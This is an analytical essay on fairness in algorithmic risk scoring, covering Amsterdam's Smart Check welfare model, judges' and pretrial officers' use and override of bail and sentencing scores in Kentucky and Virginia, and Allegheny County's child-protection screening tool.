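Some arithmetic supports the second point. Out of 1,600 applications, 3 per cent is 48. A model that caught all 48 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would still send 155 people to an investigator needlessly. But the council's figure understates the possible benefit, because Smart Check looked for incorrect applications of any kind, including honest mistakes.

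Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Fear may have played a part, but the resistance was not unique to Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which offering benefit recipients a right of appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved Smart Check, but the council was asking whether the city should score applicants at all. People skip that question when they fall into the solutionism trap, and no test of the model could answer it.

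### Four measures of the first model

In May 2022 analysts ran the model, Smart Check, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the city published the same month, says that biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither.

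The analysts also tested their own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
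| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The false positive share and the false positive rate are based on the same wrong flags, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of a group with nothing to investigate. The rest of the group is the base rate. For Dutch applicants, the proportion with nothing to investigate is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53.0 per cent, so the base rate is 47.0 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3 per cent, so the base rate is 59.7 per cent. All four cells of the confusion matrix can then be filled in.

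| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Correctly left alone | 393 | 226 |

Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind its four measures. Base rates of 47 and 60 per cent are implausible for ordinary applications but fit the training and test data, in which over half the cases were positive. However, the two false positive shares differ by 29 per cent, which matches the gap of about 30 per cent in the test on the 2021–22 applications. The figures are good enough to show how the metrics conflict, but they are a poor guide to how many Amsterdammers the model would have flagged.

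An equation in Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, shows where the conflict comes from. If *p* is the base rate, FDR the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44. Nearly the whole gap comes from the first factor, which depends only on the base rate and by itself makes the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times as high. The differences in the other two factors almost cancel out, because the model's flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right, which lowers the second factor, but the model also caught more of their problems, which raises the third.

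The difference in base rates between people with and without Dutch citizenship would justify the model's results only if those rates were accurate. The rates are based on past investigators' decisions, and if those investigators were harsher on people without Dutch citizenship, they caused part of the difference.

Equalising the city's chosen metric would also have left much of this gap. If the developers had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70 per cent, a harmless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a harmless Dutch applicant.

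### What the impossibility result rules out

Under the impossibility theorem, as Bell and colleagues restate it, an imperfect model cannot have exactly the same false positive rate, false negative rate and precision (one minus the false discovery rate) in two groups with different base rates. The gaps between the groups can still all shrink together, so the theorem does not support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

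If the base rates stayed at 47 and 60 per cent, a better model might catch 60 per cent of the real problems in each group, while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of harmless Dutch applicants and 25 per cent of harmless non-Dutch ones. Compared with Amsterdam's first model, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 5, and the gap in false negative rates from 15 points to none. The gap in false discovery rates would also narrow slightly, from 6.3 points to 5.6, and neither group would do worse on any of the three rates. But these gains depend on building a more accurate model. With the model it had, the city could reduce wrongful flags of non-Dutch applicants mainly by flagging fewer of them. That would tend to lower their false discovery rate, which was already below the Dutch rate, and so widen the gap between the two. The gap did grow after the city's correction.

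Bell and colleagues argue that organisations seldom need exact equality. If they accept differences of up to 5 points on each measure, many combinations of error rates satisfy all three measures, as long as base rates differ by less than 20 points. Amsterdam's base rates differed by about 13 points. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted the outputs of existing models and improved fairness under three conflicting definitions at once, with little loss of performance.

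Neither result shows that Amsterdam could have done it. In their experiments on real data, Bell and colleagues looked for a fair selection of people whose outcomes they already knew. Such a selection may exist even if no model could find it from 15 features. There is also less room for a fair selection when base rates are far from 50 per cent, as they are among ordinary welfare applicants. There is even less room for combined groups such as migrant women, because base rates differ at least as much between these groups as between the larger groups they belong to.

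### Reweighting and the parents

The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data by nationality. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and each mistake counts in proportion to the weight of the case. The team gave more weight to non-Western applicants who should not be flagged, so wrongly flagging one of them added more to the error. This made the model less likely to rely on features that correlate with a non-Western nationality.

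This worked by the city's own measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. City staff did not notice because they had not checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the change in the totals but could not trace its cause. One possible explanation is that a weight applies to everything recorded about an applicant. If many of the Western applicants with real problems were full-time parents, giving their cases more weight would also have strengthened the model's association between parents' circumstances and problems.

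Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem. He wrote that correcting the model for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

Weerts objects that this kind of correction ignores the cause of the gap. The model may predict less well for one group, in which case developers need better data about that group. The labels may be wrong, and equalising error rates may then not reach the right people, because nobody knows which labels to distrust. Or the groups may really differ because society treats them differently, and whether to compensate for that is a political and legal question. Reweighting makes the same correction in all three cases. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They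 Harm* (2026) cites a hiring example in which researchers resampled the data until standard measures showed parity, but a comparison with audit-study data still found a disparity of about 10 per cent.

None of Weerts's 14 interviewees used such techniques, and several were reluctant to. The sample is small, but it suggests that Amsterdam's reweighting of its data was unusual in the Dutch public sector.

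### The pilot

The city piloted the reweighted model on live applications in 2023. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register of government algorithms, gives the pilot's dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

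Smart Check flagged more people than the old procedure had, and its flags were justified about as often as the caseworkers'. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants.

Accounts differ on how well the city could compare the model with human reviewers. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. The register supports Lighthouse Reports' account, since it describes officers checking labels the model had already assigned. An officer who has seen the label can no longer judge the application independently, so the fairest comparison is with the caseworkers' earlier results, which came from different applicants.

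### Why did the bias reverse?

The extra flags and the reversed bias may have had separate causes. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. Over half of the training cases were positive, so the model predicted far more problems than ordinary applicants have. The city could have corrected this easily by raising the threshold.

However, the mismatch between training data and real applicants does not explain the reversal, because on its own it should have hurt non-Dutch applicants. Suppose reweighting equalised the false positive shares in data with base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Harmless people were a smaller part of the non-Dutch group, so the model would have wrongly flagged harmless non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as harmless Dutch ones. Nearly everybody in both groups of ordinary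 applicants is harmless, so if these error rates had stayed the same, the non-Dutch false positive share would have been about 1.3 times the Dutch one. The pilot found the opposite, so something else must have changed.

The threshold might have contributed if many harmless Dutch applicants happened to score just above 0.56. The two groups of applicants may also have differed, since the first test covered applications from the eleven months ending in March 2022 and the pilot covered only a few months of 2023.

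The officers judging the flags may also have applied a different standard from the earlier investigators. Whether an application was "investigation-worthy" was a matter of opinion. If the officers were more forgiving of Dutch applicants, they would have produced more false positives in that group even with the same model. This is worth testing because the pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, women and Dutch citizens. Two officers could separately judge the same files without seeing the applicant's nationality, though Weerts found that repeated checks of this kind are sometimes impractical.

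Chance could also plausibly explain the 22 per cent figure, which Lighthouse Reports gives without a margin of error. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If it had instead wrongly flagged 160 of the men and 195 of the women, the ratio would be about the same, but such a gap would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports also obtained results for eight groupings, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. Some of Weerts's interviewees asked for guidance on how to test small datasets and many groups at once.

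The published totals are not enough to explain the reversal, and the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran the analysis for Lighthouse Reports. Chance and inconsistent labels seem the most likely reasons, because either could shift errors from one group to another without any change to the model.

The abstraction error was to assume that a false positive share that was equal across groups in one dataset would stay equal when the model was used in the office. The badly set threshold was an ordinary technical fault with a standard remedy. In the register, officials said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists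 both advantages.

### Stopping the project

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about twelve more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

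De Zwart said officials had used every instrument in the responsible-AI toolkit and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government should use data about the past to judge how people will behave. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that councillors heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. A Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie, has since made the same complaint about data-driven profiling in general, finding that authorities often present it as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable.

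The pilot's failure shows that the council's practical worry about a discriminatory system was reasonable. It cannot show that scoring is wrong in principle, because someone who holds that view would have rejected a fair and accurate Smart Check as well.

The city returned to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, regards that as a decision too, though few people treated it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always thought so.

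Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and its flags were right no more often than theirs, so the city had good reason to drop it even if it held both to the same standard. Chen's complaint is more convincing about what followed, because under that standard the city should also have done something about the caseworkers.

According to Weerts, indirect discrimination under Dutch law occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. This covers a caseworker's habits as well as a model. A selective check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, and the American four-fifths rule does not apply in the Netherlands. An organisation has to show that its selection serves a legitimate aim, works, and does no more harm than necessary, and that no reasonable alternative would treat groups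 more equally.

Fairness metrics can help compare groups, but they cannot show whether a difference is justified. Amsterdam's metric, the false positive share, was an awkward choice even for the comparison. The law compares people in similar situations, which suggests using the false positive rate, the proportion of applicants with nothing to investigate who are wrongly flagged. The false positive share instead divides the number wrongly flagged by all applicants in the group, including those who did have a problem. Smart Check would have been hard to defend in any case, because in its pilot it did no better than the people it was replacing.

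In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts said that profiling should be possible in some cases if an organisation really does it well, but that the cost raises the question of whether the money would be better spent on preventing fraud. One interviewee in her study pointed out that some groups are checked more often because they misunderstand what they have to report, which better information could fix. De Zwart would rather have the city use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

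Well before anyone tested Smart Check, councillors had asked how the city prevented bias in the handling of welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). The city later promised a report on human bias in the process. By June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, and does not appear to have published it since.

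## Judges and pretrial officers who override risk scores

Smart Check never went beyond its pilot, so nobody learned how Amsterdam's officers would have treated its flags after a few years of use. American courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study this. Judges there almost always have the final say. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the tools' effects "depend crucially on how judges use them".

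### How a score reaches a judge

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how bail was set in Kentucky in 2011. After the police booked someone into jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the person and filled in a checklist. Some answers added points, such as a past missed court date or another pending case. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. Albright calls bail "lenient" if the defendant could leave jail without putting up money.

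A risk level predicts how likely a defendant is, compared with others, to miss court or be arrested again, but it does not specify what the judge should do. A recommendation attaches an action to the prediction, so somebody has to choose the score at which the advice changes. In June 2011 a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, began recommending lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how officers calculated the scores. In setting that cutoff, legislators were deciding how many people should have to pay for their release. About 90 per cent of cases qualified for lenient bail, but judges had been granting it in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

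According to *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), pretrial officers in Virginia look up a defendant's risk level and type of charge in a table to find the recommendation to release or detain. Two people with the same risk score can therefore get different recommendations if their charges differ.

### What Kentucky's judges did with the advice

Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the 2011 law changed bail-setting substantially but only slightly increased the number of people released. The two results are compatible because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Over time, judges returned to their earlier practices.

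After allowing for differing trends between regions, Stevenson found no change in the racial gap in detention. Judges could still have treated the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. In research that Riley reviews, including an earlier paper by Albright on the same law, judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and counted against Black and Latino ones. Overrides of this kind led from equal recommendations to unequal releases in the invented court described earlier.

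The law changed several things at once, so its overall effect does not show which change judges were responding to. In her 2025 paper, Albright tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She excludes minor offences for which the law now directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

Her first design uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The law made no recommendation in their cases, but other changes in Kentucky's courts should have affected their bail too. Their rate of lenient bail hardly changed, while the rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of about half.

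The second design compares defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Someone who scores 13 is hardly less risky than someone who scores 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation for lenient bail. Judges also treated the two groups differently because they heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and because people just over the cutoff were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the gap in treatment before the law from the gap after it.

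| Gap in the rate of lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moderate–high line (risk level and recommendation differ) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| At the low–moderate line (only the risk level differs) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

People who scored 14 got lenient bail 16 per cent of the time, so 6.2 points is an increase of almost 40 per cent.

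The second row addresses the possibility that some of the 6.2 points came from judges who were hearing risk levels for the first time. Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call, but afterwards they had to include it. At the low–moderate line, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not, the gap before the law was already 80 per cent of the gap after it. Albright infers that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase in lenient bail of roughly 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases.

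She also looks at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

### Following a tool to avoid blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see the mistake when a judge detains someone who would have done nothing wrong. If the release followed an official recommendation, the judge can pass some of the blame to the legislature. Arni and Körtner suspected a similar motive among the caseworkers in Fribourg.

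The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Under the new law, a judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason. A couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even this small requirement might matter when the whole decision takes a few minutes. Some judges may also have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked. Albright's designs show that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but they provide much less evidence about why.

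Interviews give the blame explanation more support. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 per cent of all the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. Judges in one county had a "local newspaper rule" against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. One judge admitted to citing the score to justify a decision when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge did not. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite the risk score" and give their own view of the case.

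Esthappan found that judges relied on scores most when they were short of time, even if they doubted the scores were accurate. One judge looked for the score when they hadn't had a chance to read the file. Judges were more willing to set a score aside when they thought it measured the wrong thing. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. The same judge later detained a man with a low score who had used a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not count.

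Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews include examples of this, but also of judges using scores to defend leniency, and they cannot show which is more common. Albright's figures suggest that lenient advice makes decisions more lenient on net.

### Virginia's young defendants

Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored eligible people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences on their likelihood of being convicted of a new felony within three years. If the score was low enough, the judge received a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked.

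Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to a risk assessment tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. The state had no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

The working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), shows that people who only just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion got it. Sentences grew longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, so total incarceration stayed the same. This change should have reduced reoffending if the tool had helped judges identify the riskiest people, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending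 fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so they got high scores. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame, so judges held back from incarcerating the people ranked as most likely to reoffend. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if courts had followed every recommendation.

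Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with high scores.

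Virginia's other sentencing tool had the opposite of its intended effect. It applied to people convicted of rape or sexual assault and could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, but sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, the same explanation Albright gives for another state. They did not test it directly.

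Prosecutors in Virginia also exercised discretion. Only about 12 per cent of felony convictions came from trials, and the rest came from guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor and the defence often agreed on a sentence with the risk score already available. A judge had to approve the deal, but a reformer who studied only judges would leave out the prosecutor and so fall into the framing trap.

Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that Virginia judges' use of risk assessment was "highly variable" from one courtroom to the next and that the judges they surveyed were divided about it, even though other states had looked to Virginia as a model.

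### Do overrides improve on the score?

An override could improve a decision if the judge has relevant information that the tool does not use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses a randomised trial to study whether recommendations help people make better decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges the assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. In the preliminary data, providing the assessment made little overall difference to judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour.

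An average near zero can include both good and bad overrides. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) tried to separate them in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the detention was necessary. They therefore developed statistical methods to estimate what would have happened if detained people had been released. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

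The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic events. Judges tended to become harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, though that arrest had no bearing on the case before them. This is strong evidence against assuming that human review corrects a tool's mistakes. However, mistakes are defined here by whether defendants go on to miss court or commit crimes, and a judge may have had other aims.

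### Overrides before the hearing

Pretrial officers may change a risk tool's recommendation before it reaches the courtroom. Riley interviewed 74 people in the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers and attended bail hearings. Virginia's officers may formally override the tool if they explain why in writing, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15 per cent of cases. Some officers avoided the limit by describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances to the court without recording an override.

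Others changed the answers that went into the score. One officer said that when a defendant was close to a cutoff, he would "play with" the answers on employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually did not, but when it did, he sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was legitimate.

Officers can also disagree in good faith about what to enter. One officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, even if it was informal, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Some defendants never get a score because jail staff report that they refused the interview. Pretrial officers suspected that staff sometimes said this to avoid arranging one, but a judge may read a missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

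Officers gave Riley several reasons for overriding. One would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user because she expected the person to end up dead or back in jail. The tool predicts missed hearings and new arrests, and she was trying to prevent a different harm. Another officer opposed release in rape cases whatever the score, so that the pretrial office would not be blamed if anything went wrong. He preferred to "let the judge override me". One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was generated automatically and was not the opinion of any employee. Officers were leaving risky release decisions to judges, while judges in the courts Esthappan studied were citing the score.

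These accounts do not show how common each practice is, but they expose a weakness in using records to hold people to account. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument for algorithms depends on a log of overrides, which contains only the formal ones. If an officer changes an employment answer and the recommendation flips from detention to release, the log will show that the officer agreed with the tool. To detect this, an auditor would have to recheck a sample of the answers against the interviews.

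### Should courts limit discretion?

Some researchers conclude from evidence like this that discretion keeps risk tools from doing what their designers promised. Esthappan argues that removing bias from the scores would not remove the bias in how judges use them, and Riley would prefer that states presume release before trial or send people to mental health and addiction services before an arrest. Others conclude that courts should narrow discretion so that the tools can work. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's results support this for most judges, and Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a tool can deliver reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring it.

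Both conclusions treat the tool's recommendation as the right result, which is easier to defend for bail than for sentencing because bail has a narrow legal purpose. The judge is supposed to set the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A judge who predicts misconduct less accurately than a checklist, and detains people as a result, is failing at that task. The officer who wanted the heroin user in jail for the user's own protection had a humane motive, but protecting defendants from themselves is not part of bail's purpose. The judge who worried about the extended magazine had a better case, because public safety includes how much harm a person might do, which the tool did not measure.

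A sentence is also meant to punish people in proportion to their blame and, in many courts, to help reform them. A Virginia judge who spared a 20-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk accurately and decided that youth mattered more. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how much a court should care about blame, which can't be determined from reoffending rates.

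Even for bail, narrowing discretion mostly moves it to someone else. Kentucky's legislators exercised it when they set the cutoff at 14. That choice may well be better made in an elected legislature than in a hurried phone call, provided legislators openly debate it as a choice about how much risk to accept. Enforcing such a rule is also harder than passing it. Kentucky now calculates scores in state-run call centres, which leaves less room to adjust the inputs, but its officers still write reports that can influence a judge. Closer supervision would reduce officers' autonomy, and Riley points out that their judgement can be useful in unusual cases that the tool's data hardly cover.

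Albright's findings suggest a less forceful approach: making the lenient choice safer for judges. Kentucky's law did this by recommending leniency for low and moderate scores and recommending nothing for high ones. Advice to detain could make leniency riskier for judges. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail went on to kill, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could therefore issue recommendations only for release. It would also have to keep counting how many people leave jail, since in Kentucky bail terms changed much more than releases did and the change wore off.

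## Risk scores in child-protection offices

Kentucky's law gave advice for low and moderate risk scores, while Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, set a default mainly for the highest scores. Since August 2016, county staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls it a "decision-support tool", and a supervisor still makes the final decision.

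### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours can all report a concern about a child. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The county can investigate the other reports ("screen them in") or dismiss them ("screen them out"). Most of these reports allege neglect. They make up 85 per cent of the total, and the tool plays a part only in decisions about them.

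A call screener takes down the allegation, identifies the people in the household, looks through their records and then runs the tool. It combines information on earlier reports, foster care, courts, jail and other county services with the child's birth record. Race is not an input. For each child, the model estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software converts this into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score in the household.

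The score is a ranking, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar tool in Colorado, where the chance of removal was below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a 15 and 48 per cent for a 20, the highest score.

The first version of the Allegheny tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. In a 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that it dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

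If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it defaults to dismissal. Supervisors can override both defaults. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that in the tool's early years supervisors dismissed the reports of 21 per cent of the children it had marked for mandatory investigation. The investigators who visit the home never see the score, so it cannot directly influence the removal decisions it is meant to predict.

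Allegheny County wanted more consistent decisions. Its Department of Human Services says that before it had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But those risk levels come from the tool itself, and a screener may have had good reason to investigate a low-scoring family if the caller described something alarming.

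### Workers alone, the tool alone and workers with the tool

Researchers have compared three ways of making these decisions, and people who discuss the results often confuse the three. For each one, Cheng and colleagues counted the children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated or would have investigated.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
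| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The tool never decided alone, so for the last row Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They concluded that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity from 20 points to 9. Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the tool reduced the workers' disparity, which corresponds to comparing the first two rows. Both conclusions can be true because they compare workers using the tool with different alternatives, the tool alone in the first case and workers without the tool in the second.

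An auditor who tested only the tool would have found the 20-point gap and might have told the county to scrap the tool, although the gap in actual decisions was smaller than before. The abstraction error would have made the tool's effects in Allegheny look less fair than they were, not fairer as in the invented court.

The tool-alone comparison is useful even though the county never meant to use the tool without people, which is why Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison as purely theoretical. Nearly 30 per cent of the children in discretionary reports had scores high enough to trigger the mandatory label, so the tool already made a provisional decision about many of them. Critics also fear that an agency short of money might one day automate the rest, and the third row gives some indication of how that could affect Black families.

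### How workers departed from the score

Workers dropped a larger share of Black children than of white children from the tool's list, and added a larger share of white children to it. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors.

Most of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had little. Some complained that the tool ignored the allegation. One case scored 20, partly because the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another case scored only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems.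 The screener would have dismissed the report if it had included only one or two of those factors.

Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so correcting for that history would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. Five screeners said they also considered whether racial bias had affected who got reported. This account is plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the decisions in the table, and the researchers had shown staff the figures on the disparity before asking how they tried to be fair.

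A software fault in the tool's early period provides more evidence that workers used their own judgement. The fault gave some families the wrong score, but an analysis cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the ones displayed. The screeners had access to most of the same records as the tool and could tell when a score looked wrong.

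Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. They argue that the workers had a different aim, since a screener has to consider whether a child is safe now as well as what a court might do within two years. An override that looks like a bad prediction may therefore serve another purpose, as with Virginia's judges.

### Did the tool narrow the gap?

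The first two rows of the table are weak evidence about the tool's effect, because other things may have changed in 2016. The improvement also depends on the measure. The share of children whom the county did not investigate fell from 47.5 to 38.2 per cent among Black children and from 58.8 to 47.2 per cent among white children. The disparate impact ratio is 0.81 in both periods, so there was no improvement by that measure.

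Rittenhouse and colleagues have better evidence, from 79,725 discretionary reports made between 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar allegations, families and risk scores, the gap had been 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. It shrank most among the highest-risk reports, where the default usually applied, falling by 6 points, or 65 per cent.

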